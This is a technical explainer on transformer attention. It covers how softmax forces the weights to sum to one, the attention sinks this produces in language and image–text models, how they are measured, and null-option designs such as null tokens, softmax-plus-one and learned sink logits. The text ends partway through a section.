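# Letting attention models attend to nothing: null tokens, learned sinks and the interpretability of attention maps

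## Why ordinary attention cannot be withheld

Attention is the operation by which a neural network updates its description of one item, such as a word, by mixing in the descriptions of others, each with its own weight. It is the main component of the transformer, the design behind today's language models and most models that handle images and text together. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and its formula for attention is still the standard one. In that formula, the weights for any one item always add up to one. Training can move weight from one input to another, but it cannot lower all the weights at once, so the inputs still receive the full weight when none of them is relevant. Researchers often draw these weights as an *attention map*, where weight assigned when nothing is relevant looks the same as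 weight that reflects relevance. A *null option* is any built-in way for attention to select nothing, such as an extra learned vector that can take the weight in place of the real inputs.

### Queries, keys, values and the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small square patches in an image, and represents each as a vector (a list of numbers). An attention head, the smallest unit that carries out attention, uses learned matrices to compute from these vectors a *query* for the position it is updating, and a *key* and a *value* for every position it can draw on. The head compares the query with each key and, when they match well, passes on the content in that position's value.

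The comparison is a dot product, a single number that is large when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. For one query q and n inputs with keys k and values v:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_l}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j$$

The s are scores, the a are attention weights, o is the head's output and d_k is the number of dimensions in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by the square root of d_k because they suspected that large dot products would make the softmax's gradients too small to train on. The softmax is the function in the middle. Exponentials are always positive, so every weight is above zero, and each is divided by the sum of them all, so the weights total exactly one. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) calls softmax *dense* because it gives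 some weight to every region of an image, including the irrelevant ones.

Masking forces an attention weight to zero by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Language models use it to keep a word from attending to later words. But masking only narrows the set of inputs, and the weights on those that remain still sum to one.

A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model) and adds their joint output to its input vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "residual stream" for this running total of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Heads contribute to it independently. The paper also points out that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it moves, and an attention map records only where the information comes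 from.

Because a head's output is added to the existing representation, a head with nothing useful to add should contribute zero. *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) argues that softmax is therefore the wrong tool, because it is suited to choosing among alternatives, while attention is closer to an optional annotation. Miller expects the problem to be worse with many heads per layer, because specialised heads have nothing to contribute more often than general ones do.

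### Why "nothing matches" looks like "everything matches"

Take three inputs that all match the query badly, with scores of −2 each. The exponential of −2 is about 0.135, the three of them sum to 0.406, and each weight is one third. Now take three inputs that all match well, with scores of +2. The exponentials are about 7.39, the sum is 22.2, and each weight is again one third. The reason is general. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels:

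$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_l e^{s_l + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_j}}{e^{c} \sum_l e^{s_l}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

This property is called shift invariance. The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so they do not reflect how well the query matches the keys overall. This is as true of peaked maps as of flat ones.

| Scores | Plain description | Weights |
|---|---|---|
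| −2, −2, −2 | nothing matches | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 2 | everything matches equally | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| −6, −8, −8 | all bad, one slightly less so | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 8, 6, 6 | all good, one slightly better | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |

The third row is more troublesome for anyone reading an attention map. An input with 79% of the weight looks like a confident match, but it may be a poor match among even worse ones.

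*Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) describes this as a difference between relative and absolute relevance. Under softmax, an input's apparent relevance depends on its competitors, and no set of scores can reject every input. Miller notes that if k equal scores fall together, each weight stays at 1/k however far they fall. The raw scores don't give a reliable level of match either. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves the weights unchanged, so nothing in training fixes what a score of −2 means. The "plain descriptions" in the table were assigned for the sake of the example.

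Some evidence suggests that training pushes towards weaker attention overall. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the average size of the query–key dot products shrank steadily while they pretrained a language model with three billion parameters. They interpret this as the model learning to weaken the competition among tokens, which the fixed total of the attention weights prevents it from doing fully. That is one plausible interpretation, but the measure is an average over all layers, heads and positions, so it shows little about any single head.

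### Attention sinks

Trained language models tend to put the unneeded weight in one place. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that beyond the bottom two layers of Meta's Llama-2-7B, heads attended heavily to the first token of the text, whatever it was. An *attention sink*, their name for such a token, is an input position that draws a large share of attention from many queries regardless of its meaning.

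Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the opening tokens matters. When they limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens, which excluded the opening ones, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens alongside the most recent 1,020 brought it back to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words themselves hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the requirement that attention weights sum to one, and the choice of the first tokens to the fact that every later token can attend to them.

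*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) uses the term "attention underload" for cases where no token is relevant but softmax must still allocate weight. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink must form in one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. As the error of a single-layer softmax model goes to zero, its weight on the fixed opening token must approach one at every position without a trigger. With several layers, at least one layer must form a sink at some such position. A version that replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to sum to a fixed total, solves the task exactly with no weight on the opening token. The task is artificial, but researchers have found heads in real models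 that behave similarly, acting on a particular cue and otherwise attending to the first token.

It may seem odd that a head obliged to spend all its weight can output zero in the first place. It does so through the values. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a weight of 0.95 on it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, put a bound on how much weight this takes. Suppose one input has a value vector of length at most c₀, while every other input pushes the output by at least c₁ in some shared direction. To keep the output no longer than δ, the head must put at least this much weight on the small one:

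$$a_{\text{small}} \ge \frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_0 + c_1}$$

With c₁ at 1 and the other two quantities at 0.05, that is about 90%. This assumes that the values share a direction. Values that point in opposing directions can cancel, so a head could produce little output even with its weight spread widely. But in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained small models to suppress their output for some tokens, and every run produced a sink rather than cancellation.

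So ordinary attention can withhold its effect, but the map then shows nearly all the weight on an input of no interest. Fesser and colleagues report that some sinks have value vectors of normal size and send a shared signal to many positions. In the map, these sinks and the ones with little effect both appear as a bright vertical stripe, so telling them apart requires the value vectors.

### What the weights are shared over

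All of this applies to both main kinds of attention. In *self-attention*, the queries, keys and values come from one source, such as the words of a sentence. In *cross-attention*, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. The original transformer used cross-attention to connect the sentence it was producing to the sentence it was translating. Image–text models use it to connect words with parts of a picture.

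*That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) studies GLoRIA, a chest X-ray model that learns by matching images with sentences from radiologists' reports. Each piece of text supplies a query, the regions of the image supply the keys, and the softmax runs over the regions. (GLoRIA divides by a tunable constant instead of the square root of d_k, which makes no difference here.) In the report sentence "Small right pleural effusion is stable," the words "right" and "effusion" can be matched to parts of the image. The word "stable" compares this X-ray with an earlier one, but its attention weights over the regions of this image must still sum to 1.

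In models that generate images from text, the direction is usually reversed. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes each location in the image as a query whose weights form a distribution over the words of the prompt. A map for the word "dog" collects one weight from each location, and it can be faint everywhere because its total over the image isn't fixed. But the weights at each location must sum to one, so a patch of blank sky has to divide its attention among the prompt's tokens even if none of them describes sky.

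Chat models that accept images use a third arrangement, with a single softmax over the system prompt, the image patches, the user's question and the reply so far. Any weight given to the text is therefore unavailable to the image. *MINT* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2025) measured attention in the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B as it responded to 500 photographs. The system prompt received the largest share, although it held no information about the photographs, and the image received almost none from the third layer on. To interpret an attention map, a reader needs to know which weights sum to one, because any leftover weight will be somewhere among them.

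### From weights to a heatmap

The model's weights over an image are a list of numbers, one per patch. Wang and colleagues describe in full how they turn this list into a picture. For LLaVA-1.5, they arrange the 576 weights in a 24 by 24 grid, subtract the smallest weight from each, and divide by the difference between the largest and smallest, so that the values run from 0 to 1. They then assign colours to the values, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image (336 by 336 pixels), and lay it over the image at 50% opacity. *FOCUS* (2026) uses nearly the same method. McInerney and colleagues start from a sentence rather than a single token, so they average the weights over its words before enlarging the grid.

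The rescaling step can be misleading because it stretches any map to the full range of colours. A nearly flat set of weights, all close to 1/576, can still show a red patch. Rescaling also hides the total, so an image that received 2% of the attention looks the same as one that received 90% if the pattern within them is the same.

### Why people read the maps, and what a null option might fix

Researchers read these maps as explanations before the transformer existed, and the paper that introduced it encouraged the habit. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention could make models more interpretable, and printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The weights also resemble probabilities, since they are positive and sum to one, and *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, states that they can be interpreted as the probability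 that an element is relevant. Doctors have a practical reason to read the maps this way, because they cannot otherwise tell whether a model relies on a clinical sign or an artefact of the data. A highlighted region appears to show which, but McInerney and colleagues warn that it can also give false confidence. When they swapped "left" and "right" in the report sentences, the published GLoRIA model's maps overlapped the originally marked regions about as well as before. Researchers separately dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output even in good conditions.

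A null option might improve attention maps in two ways that are easy to confuse. It could remove meaningless weight from the map by giving that weight somewhere else to go, and it could make the map depend on the query, which in an image–text model is the text. Either could happen without the other. For example, a model might put its attention for the word "stable" on the null option and still highlight the same lung for "left" and "right".

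The simplest null options add one term to the softmax denominator. For a given set of scores, this shrinks all the real weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. The rescaling in the heatmap recipe then undoes the shrinkage, so the heatmap looks the same unless it also displays the share that went to the null option. Any evidence for the first hope must appear in that share, called the *null mass*. The second hope requires the pattern within the image to change, which can happen only if training with the null option leads the model to different scores.

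McInerney and colleagues gave their X-ray model the option to attend to nothing, and report that this may slightly harm performance on the task the model was trained for. Experiments can test whether the option removes empty weight from the map, whether the map changes when the text does, and how much accuracy the model loses.

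## Signs that a model is attending where it has nothing to read

Anyone deciding whether to add a null option can check if the model has already learned a substitute. The main sign is an attention sink whose value vector is too small to affect the output much. In image models, the attention map may instead highlight the edges and corners of an X-ray, or patches of plain background.

### Early observations in BERT and GPT-2

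Researchers noticed the pattern several years before Xiao and colleagues named it. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They gave it about 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, each pair up to 128 tokens long, with a separator token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would receive about 1.6%.

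Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separators is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs with 87% accuracy. Words that aren't nouns have no such verb to attend to, and in that head they mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues also found that from layer 5 on, where attention to the separators becomes high, slightly changing it would have very little effect on BERT's predictions. The separators don't seem to store a summary of the paragraph for other heads to read. If they did, their own queries should draw on the whole paragraph, but more than 90% of their attention went to the separators themselves.

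GPT-2 predicts the next word, so its tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the smallest version of GPT-2 directed 57% of its attention to the first token of a sentence, and that some heads directed over 97% there. Some of this is unavoidable, because the first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first. But in a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length in their data, evenly spread attention would give the first token only 14%.

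Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis. For one measure, they dropped every token that put over 90% of its attention on the first token, then rescaled each remaining token's other weights to sum to one. Rescaling the dropped tokens' small leftover weights would have made them look like strong patterns. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) suggested giving GPT-2 a dedicated null position. This would make the model easier to interpret by separating null attention from meaningful attention to the first word, though its effect on performance was unclear.

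### The value-norm check

These studies looked mainly at attention weights, but what an input adds to the output also depends on its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the two together. If f_j is the value vector of input j after the head's output matrix has transformed it, then

$$o = \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \lVert a_j f_j \rVert = a_j \lVert f_j \rVert$$

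The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. Comparing contributions instead of weights is the *value-norm check*. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a separator and 0.1 to an ordinary word:

| Input | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Ordinary word | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The attention map makes the separator look nine times as important as the word, but the word contributes more than twice as much to the output. If the separator's value vector also had a length of 1, its contribution would be 0.9 and the map would be roughly right. The first case, where the separator's value vector is short, is a *no-op sink*, and the second is a *broadcast sink*, the kind Fesser and colleagues found sending a shared signal to many positions.

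When Kobayashi and colleagues applied the check to BERT, using the text from Clark and colleagues' study, the separators contributed little despite their large weights. Separators that received more weight tended to have shorter value vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This also explains why changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions. If the other weights stay fixed, a small change in one weight changes the output in proportion to that input's value vector, so when the vector is very short, the output hardly changes. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model, where the same measure matched words across the two languages more accurately than weights alone.

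The check measures the length of each contribution but not its direction, so it can miss large contributions that cancel each other and small ones that matter to a later layer. A more direct test is to set the head's output to zero and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

### The sink rate

Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, so inspecting every map is impractical. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, defined a summary measure. For each head, they average the weight that all T tokens of a text give to the first token. The *sink rate* is the share of heads, across all layers, whose average exceeds a threshold ε:

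$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha_1 > \varepsilon}{\text{total number of heads}}$$

Here A_{i,1} is the attention weight from token i to the first token. Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and say there is no principled way to find the best value. They also fix the text length T, usually at 64 tokens, because it affects the result. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.07 on 64 tokens but 0.34 on eight, so the measure would count it as a sink on very short texts.

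Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on ordinary text, on random tokens, and on one token repeated throughout:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The random-token results show that sinks don't depend on meaningful text. The zeros in the last column arise because Mistral and the LLaMA models represent position only within the attention calculation. Copies of a repeated token therefore have identical internal vectors, so each becomes as much of a sink as the first, and the weight is spread over all of them. This means the sink rate can be low even when heads are forced to attend and have found nothing relevant.

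The first-position measure can also miss a sink in another position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time. It is safer to average the attention that every position receives and see which positions stand out. It also helps to report results by layer. In the language model Qwen3-4B, for example, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that the sink becomes prominent only after layer 7. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapted the measure, with the same threshold of 0.3, to Mamba, which is not a transformer and has no explicit attention weights.

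The sink rate measures only attention weights, so it needs the value-norm check too. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than average, as a no-op sink requires.

### Active and dormant heads

BERT's verb-finding head suggests that sinks form because a specialised head is useful for some tokens and not for others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) tests this idea with an artificial task in which the model reads a string of characters and predicts the next one. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

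Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head. The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, predicted the ordinary characters, and the attention head did the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else, it attended to the start token, which had the smallest value vector. When the researchers switched the head off, copying failed but the ordinary predictions were unaffected. They call a head *active* when it contributes substantially to the output and *dormant* when it contributes very little.

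Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama 2-7B, where one head in layer 16 attended to varied tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. Setting the head's output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. They chose this head because it was easy to interpret, but they report that many others also depend on context. A head that looks like a permanent sink when tested on prose may therefore be useful on other kinds of text.

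Guo and colleagues also explain how training could give a token both a large attention weight and a small value vector. Suppose the model already predicts well without the head. Anything the head adds from ordinary tokens then makes the prediction worse, so training moves weight to the token with the smallest value vector. As that token's weight grows, any content in its value vector worsens the prediction more, so training shrinks the vector further. They proved that in a simplified model with the value held small, the token's score keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. Their analysis also allows equally good solutions without a strong sink, although in practice training tended to produce a strong sink. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, neither the sink nor the small value vector appeared.

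Checkpoints of the open language model OLMo-7B show a similar sequence. Guo and colleagues followed layer 24 through training, using the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The first token and the full stop soon received 90% to 100% of the attention. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors shrank well below those of the other tokens. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from one layer and one short text.

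### What changes a sink during training

Gu and colleagues trained many small language models, changing one thing at a time. Under their standard settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. Sinks appeared later with a lower learning rate, and not at all with too little training data. Their position also depended on the data, and the sink mostly moved to the second token when Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones.

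Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, the first token stopped being one, and the model's prediction error barely changed (a validation loss of 3.72 instead of 3.73). Evidently, the first token had been a sink because the model had no way to attend to nothing. They then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector and increased its length. At a length of 20, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26% went back to the first token. An input works well as a sink only if attending to it has little effect on the output.

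They also tested whether the fixed total is responsible. Sigmoid attention scores each input separately, so its weights need not sum to one. Under sigmoid, the sink rate fell from 18% to below 1%. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to one again, it rose to 30%. In a model with one billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid cut the sink rate from 45% to 2.5%, while the validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. (To calculate a sink rate for sigmoid, they rescaled its weights to sum to one, but only for the measurement.)

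Training with softmax may also concentrate attention for a reason unrelated to idle heads. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a minimal model that trains a set of value vectors together with one set of softmax weights. They proved that, for a standard classification loss, training shifts all the weight onto whichever value vector starts out slightly more useful, even though many spread-out solutions would work equally well. This could explain why attention concentrates on one token even when the task doesn't require it. It explains less about no-op sinks, because the value vector that gets all the weight in this model supplies the whole output and so cannot be close to zero.

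### The proof that softmax needs a sink

Unlike these accounts, Ran-Milo's theorem holds however training proceeds. It concerns the task of averaging the tokens so far at a trigger and outputting zero everywhere else. Each sequence contains one trigger, and the average leaves out the start token. Each token is a vector in which three coordinates mark it as the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other coordinates hold random content, except in the start token, which has no content.

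The theorem assumes that the content values are independent draws from a continuous distribution with bounded density. It measures error by the worst case over all inputs and positions. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every single-layer softmax model with an error of at most η satisfies

$$a_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the left-hand side is the weight on the start token.

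The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model regularly gives a substantial share of its attention weight to ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero. Its value matrix must then map those tokens to vectors close to zero. Their contributions can't merely cancel, because the model must also output zero on shorter sequences, where there are fewer tokens to cancel. But at the trigger, the head has to average the content of those tokens, which it can't do if the same value matrix has erased it. The start token has no content to average, so it can take the attention weight without this conflict.

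ReLU attention avoids the conflict because all its weights can be zero. In Ran-Milo's construction, the scores are positive at the trigger and zero elsewhere, and the model divides them by the number of preceding tokens to produce an average. The impossibility proof applies to any attention, not just softmax, whose weights must sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding an input never increases the weight on another. Ran-Milo therefore warns that penalising attention to the first token may just move the sink to a different position, head or layer.

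In experiments with 16-token sequences, a trained single-layer softmax model put almost all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position, with very little variation across 1,000 test inputs. A ReLU model reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight there. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, every head formed a sink. In one with four layers of four heads, some heads did not, which is consistent with the weaker theorem for deeper models. The proof covers only networks made entirely of attention layers, but the deeper models in the experiments also had residual connections. Language models can work despite small errors, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular sink in them is unavoidable.

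### The argument that sinks are useful

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated mixing can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model loses the distinctions between them. Attention that goes to a sink does not mix the other tokens, so sinks would slow this process.

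Barbero and colleagues derive a bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another. The bound adds up all the routes between the two tokens through the layers, counting each route as the product of the attention weights along it. A route through two layers with a weight of 0.1 in each counts for 0.01. If a sink takes most of the attention and reduces both weights to 0.01, the route counts for only 0.0001. More layers and longer inputs create more routes, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

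They report support for both predictions from the Llama 3.1 models and their own training runs. In the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, 80% of heads formed strong sinks. They also changed one word in a text, from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Google's Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, the model's usual sink. This shows that Gemma relies on its sink to limit mixing. But Gemma had learned to depend on that token, so the experiment cannot show that a model trained without sinks would mix too much. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models performed about as well without sinks, though only up to one billion parameters. The evidence on size is also mixed, since only one of the model families that Gu and colleagues compared showed clearly more sinks in its larger models.

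The two accounts are mostly compatible. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the smallest value vector. Avoiding over-mixing is a reason for many heads to stay inactive, and an inactive head needs a sink because its attention weights must still add up to a fixed total. A null option would limit mixing in the same way, since any weight it takes is unavailable to the other tokens. If Barbero and colleagues are right, suppressing sinks without providing a replacement would be a mistake.

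### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the calculations that create the sink in one model. GPT-2 forms each query by multiplying a token's vector by a matrix and adding a learned bias, which is the same for every token in a given head. Leaving out scaling and a smaller bias in the keys, the score from token i to token j has two parts:

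$$s_{ij} = (W_q x_i)\cdot k_j + b_q \cdot k_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on i, so it raises or lowers the score of token j equally for every query. It is unusually large for the first token. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to represent its position, and the first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into a signal with a few extremely large coordinates. In later layers, the query biases and key matrices respond strongly to those coordinates, so the first token gets a high score for every query.

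To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered parts of the model as it processed 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11, using only queries from the second half of each text because early tokens have few other positions to attend to.

| Change to the model | Average weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
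| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Give position one the position vector of position two | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions one and two | 0.035 |
| Zero three key-matrix columns at the largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's word vector | 0.561 |

Which word came first made almost no difference, but its position mattered a great deal. Other models, however, form sinks without these components. Many have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues found sinks even in models with no position encoding. Sinks evidently arise through different mechanisms in different designs, so a fix for GPT-2's mechanism may not work in other models.

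### Removing sink heads

If sink heads are mostly idle, removing them should do a model little harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scored every head in three models by its average weight on the beginning-of-sequence token, then switched heads off one at a time. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers.

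They then removed many high-scoring heads at once. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B, and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Two established pruning methods, which select components by the size of their weights or activations, did worse on these averages in every model.

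Removing the heads lowers accuracy more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 86% to 32% at the 12.5% removal ratio, whereas the larger Gemma-3-12B's fell only from 72% to 67%. Sok and colleagues scored the heads on MMLU questions, at the first step of producing an answer. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a head that is dormant at that step may become active during a long calculation, which could partly explain the loss. A high sink score is therefore good evidence that a head is idle on the text used to measure it, but weaker evidence that the model never needs it.

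The score also relies on the model using ordinary softmax. Sok and colleagues point out that in a model with a built-in outlet for unneeded attention, the first token might score low in every head even if just as many heads were idle. Finding those idle heads would require measuring the weight that goes to the outlet instead.

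## Ways to give a model the option to attend to nothing

Some methods add an extra term to the softmax that can take weight away from the real inputs. Others keep the softmax unchanged and shrink the head's output afterwards. Still others replace the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. The choice of method affects how much of the withheld attention is visible in an attention map.

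As before, let s_j, a_j and v_j be the score, weight and value of real input j. Let s₀ and v₀ be the null option's score and value, if it has them, and let the null mass, m, be its weight.

### A null token with its own key and value

The most flexible design gives the head one more input, which belongs to neither the text nor the image. This *null token* has a learned key k₀ and a learned value v₀, which are the same for every example:

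$$s_0 = \frac{q \cdot k_0}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad m = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad o = m\,v_0 + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The real weights have the same enlarged denominator, so they sum to 1 − m.

Because the null score is a dot product with the query, training can make it high for some queries and low for others. Suppose the word "stable" in an X-ray report gives three image regions scores of 1, 1 and 0. With a null score of 0, the null token receives only 0.13 of the attention. With a null score of 4, it receives 0.89. A model can therefore learn that certain words have no counterpart in an image, even when some regions score fairly high.

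PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, includes this design in its attention module. The `add_bias_kv` setting, off by default, appends a learned key and a learned value to the real ones. The name is confusing because the module's separate `bias` setting adds constants to the existing keys and values, while `add_bias_kv` adds a new position. A comment in the source code described the addition as being along the batch dimension, which separates examples, but *Add_bias_kv in MultiheadAttention*, a post on PyTorch's forum, pointed out that the code extends the sequence.

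With this setting on, the attention weights that the module returns have a column for each real input and one more for the null mass. The module averages these weights over its heads by default, so getting each head's null mass requires turning the averaging off.

### Softmax-plus-one

Miller proposed a simpler change in 2023, with the aim of compressing models rather than reading their maps. Engineers shrink language models by storing each number in fewer bits, which works badly when a few internal values are far larger than the rest. Researchers at Qualcomm had traced these outliers to softmax attention, and found over 97% of them at whitespace and punctuation. Miller blamed the fixed total of the attention weights and proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

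$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The difference shows when all the scores fall. Under ordinary softmax, three equal scores give weights of one third each, however low they are. Under softmax-plus-one, three scores of −2 give weights of 0.096 each, and three scores of −5 give 0.007 each. For k equal scores falling together, the limits are

$$\text{softmax: } a_i \to \frac{1}{k}, \qquad\qquad \text{softmax-plus-one: } a_i \to 0$$

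As all k scores fall toward negative infinity at the same rate, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 1/k. If one score falls more slowly than the others, it gets nearly all the weight. The weights sum to one in both cases, whereas under softmax-plus-one their sum goes to zero. When scores are high, the extra 1 in the denominator is negligible and the two functions nearly agree.

Miller preferred softmax-plus-one to two remedies from the Qualcomm researchers. Their clipped softmax has a gradient of zero over part of its range, so it provides no training signal there, and their gate adds millions of parameters. Softmax-plus-one always has a non-zero gradient and adds no parameters. However, Miller offered no experiments and invited readers to run them.

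Softmax-plus-one is equivalent to appending one input whose key and value are both zero. A key made entirely of zeros has a score of 0 with every query, and since e⁰ = 1, the input adds exactly 1 to the denominator. Its zero value adds nothing to the output. Miller noticed this and considered calling the function "ghostmax". Xiao and colleagues state the same equivalence and call the design a "Zero Sink".

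PyTorch's `add_zero_attn` setting, also off by default, does this. It adds one extra position to each sequence, although the documentation describes it as adding "a new batch of zeros". A developer can therefore train a model with softmax-plus-one without writing new attention code, and read the null mass from the extra column.

The zeros must enter after the layer computes its keys and values, as they do in PyTorch. If a zero vector enters the layer as an ordinary token, any bias in the layer makes the token's key and value non-zero. Miller similarly warns about testing the idea by putting a zero vector at the start of the text.

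A bias on the real keys also matters more than it did before. Suppose a layer adds the same learned vector b to every real key. This adds q·b/√d_k to every real score, and under ordinary softmax the addition cancels, because of shift invariance. With a zero key in the competition it no longer cancels, since the null score stays at 0. Subtracting the same amount from every score, including the null one, leaves the weights unchanged and shows what the bias does:

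$$s_j \to \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad s_0 \to -\frac{q \cdot b}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In a layer with a key bias b, softmax-plus-one is equivalent to adding a null token with a learned key of −b and a value of zero. The layer can therefore learn to favour the null option for particular queries.

### A learned sink logit

A *sink logit* replaces the 1 with a number that the model learns. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss language models have one for each attention head. With Z as the sum of the exponentials of the real scores, the null mass is

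$$m = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

A logit of 0 gives softmax-plus-one, and a very negative one gives something close to ordinary softmax.

For three scores of −2, Z is 0.406. The null mass is 1/1.406, or about 0.71, under softmax-plus-one, and 2.718/3.124, or about 0.87, with a sink logit of 1. If one score rises to 3, Z becomes 20.36 and the null mass drops to 0.05 or 0.12:

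| Real scores | Ordinary softmax weights | Null mass, softmax-plus-one | Null mass, sink logit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
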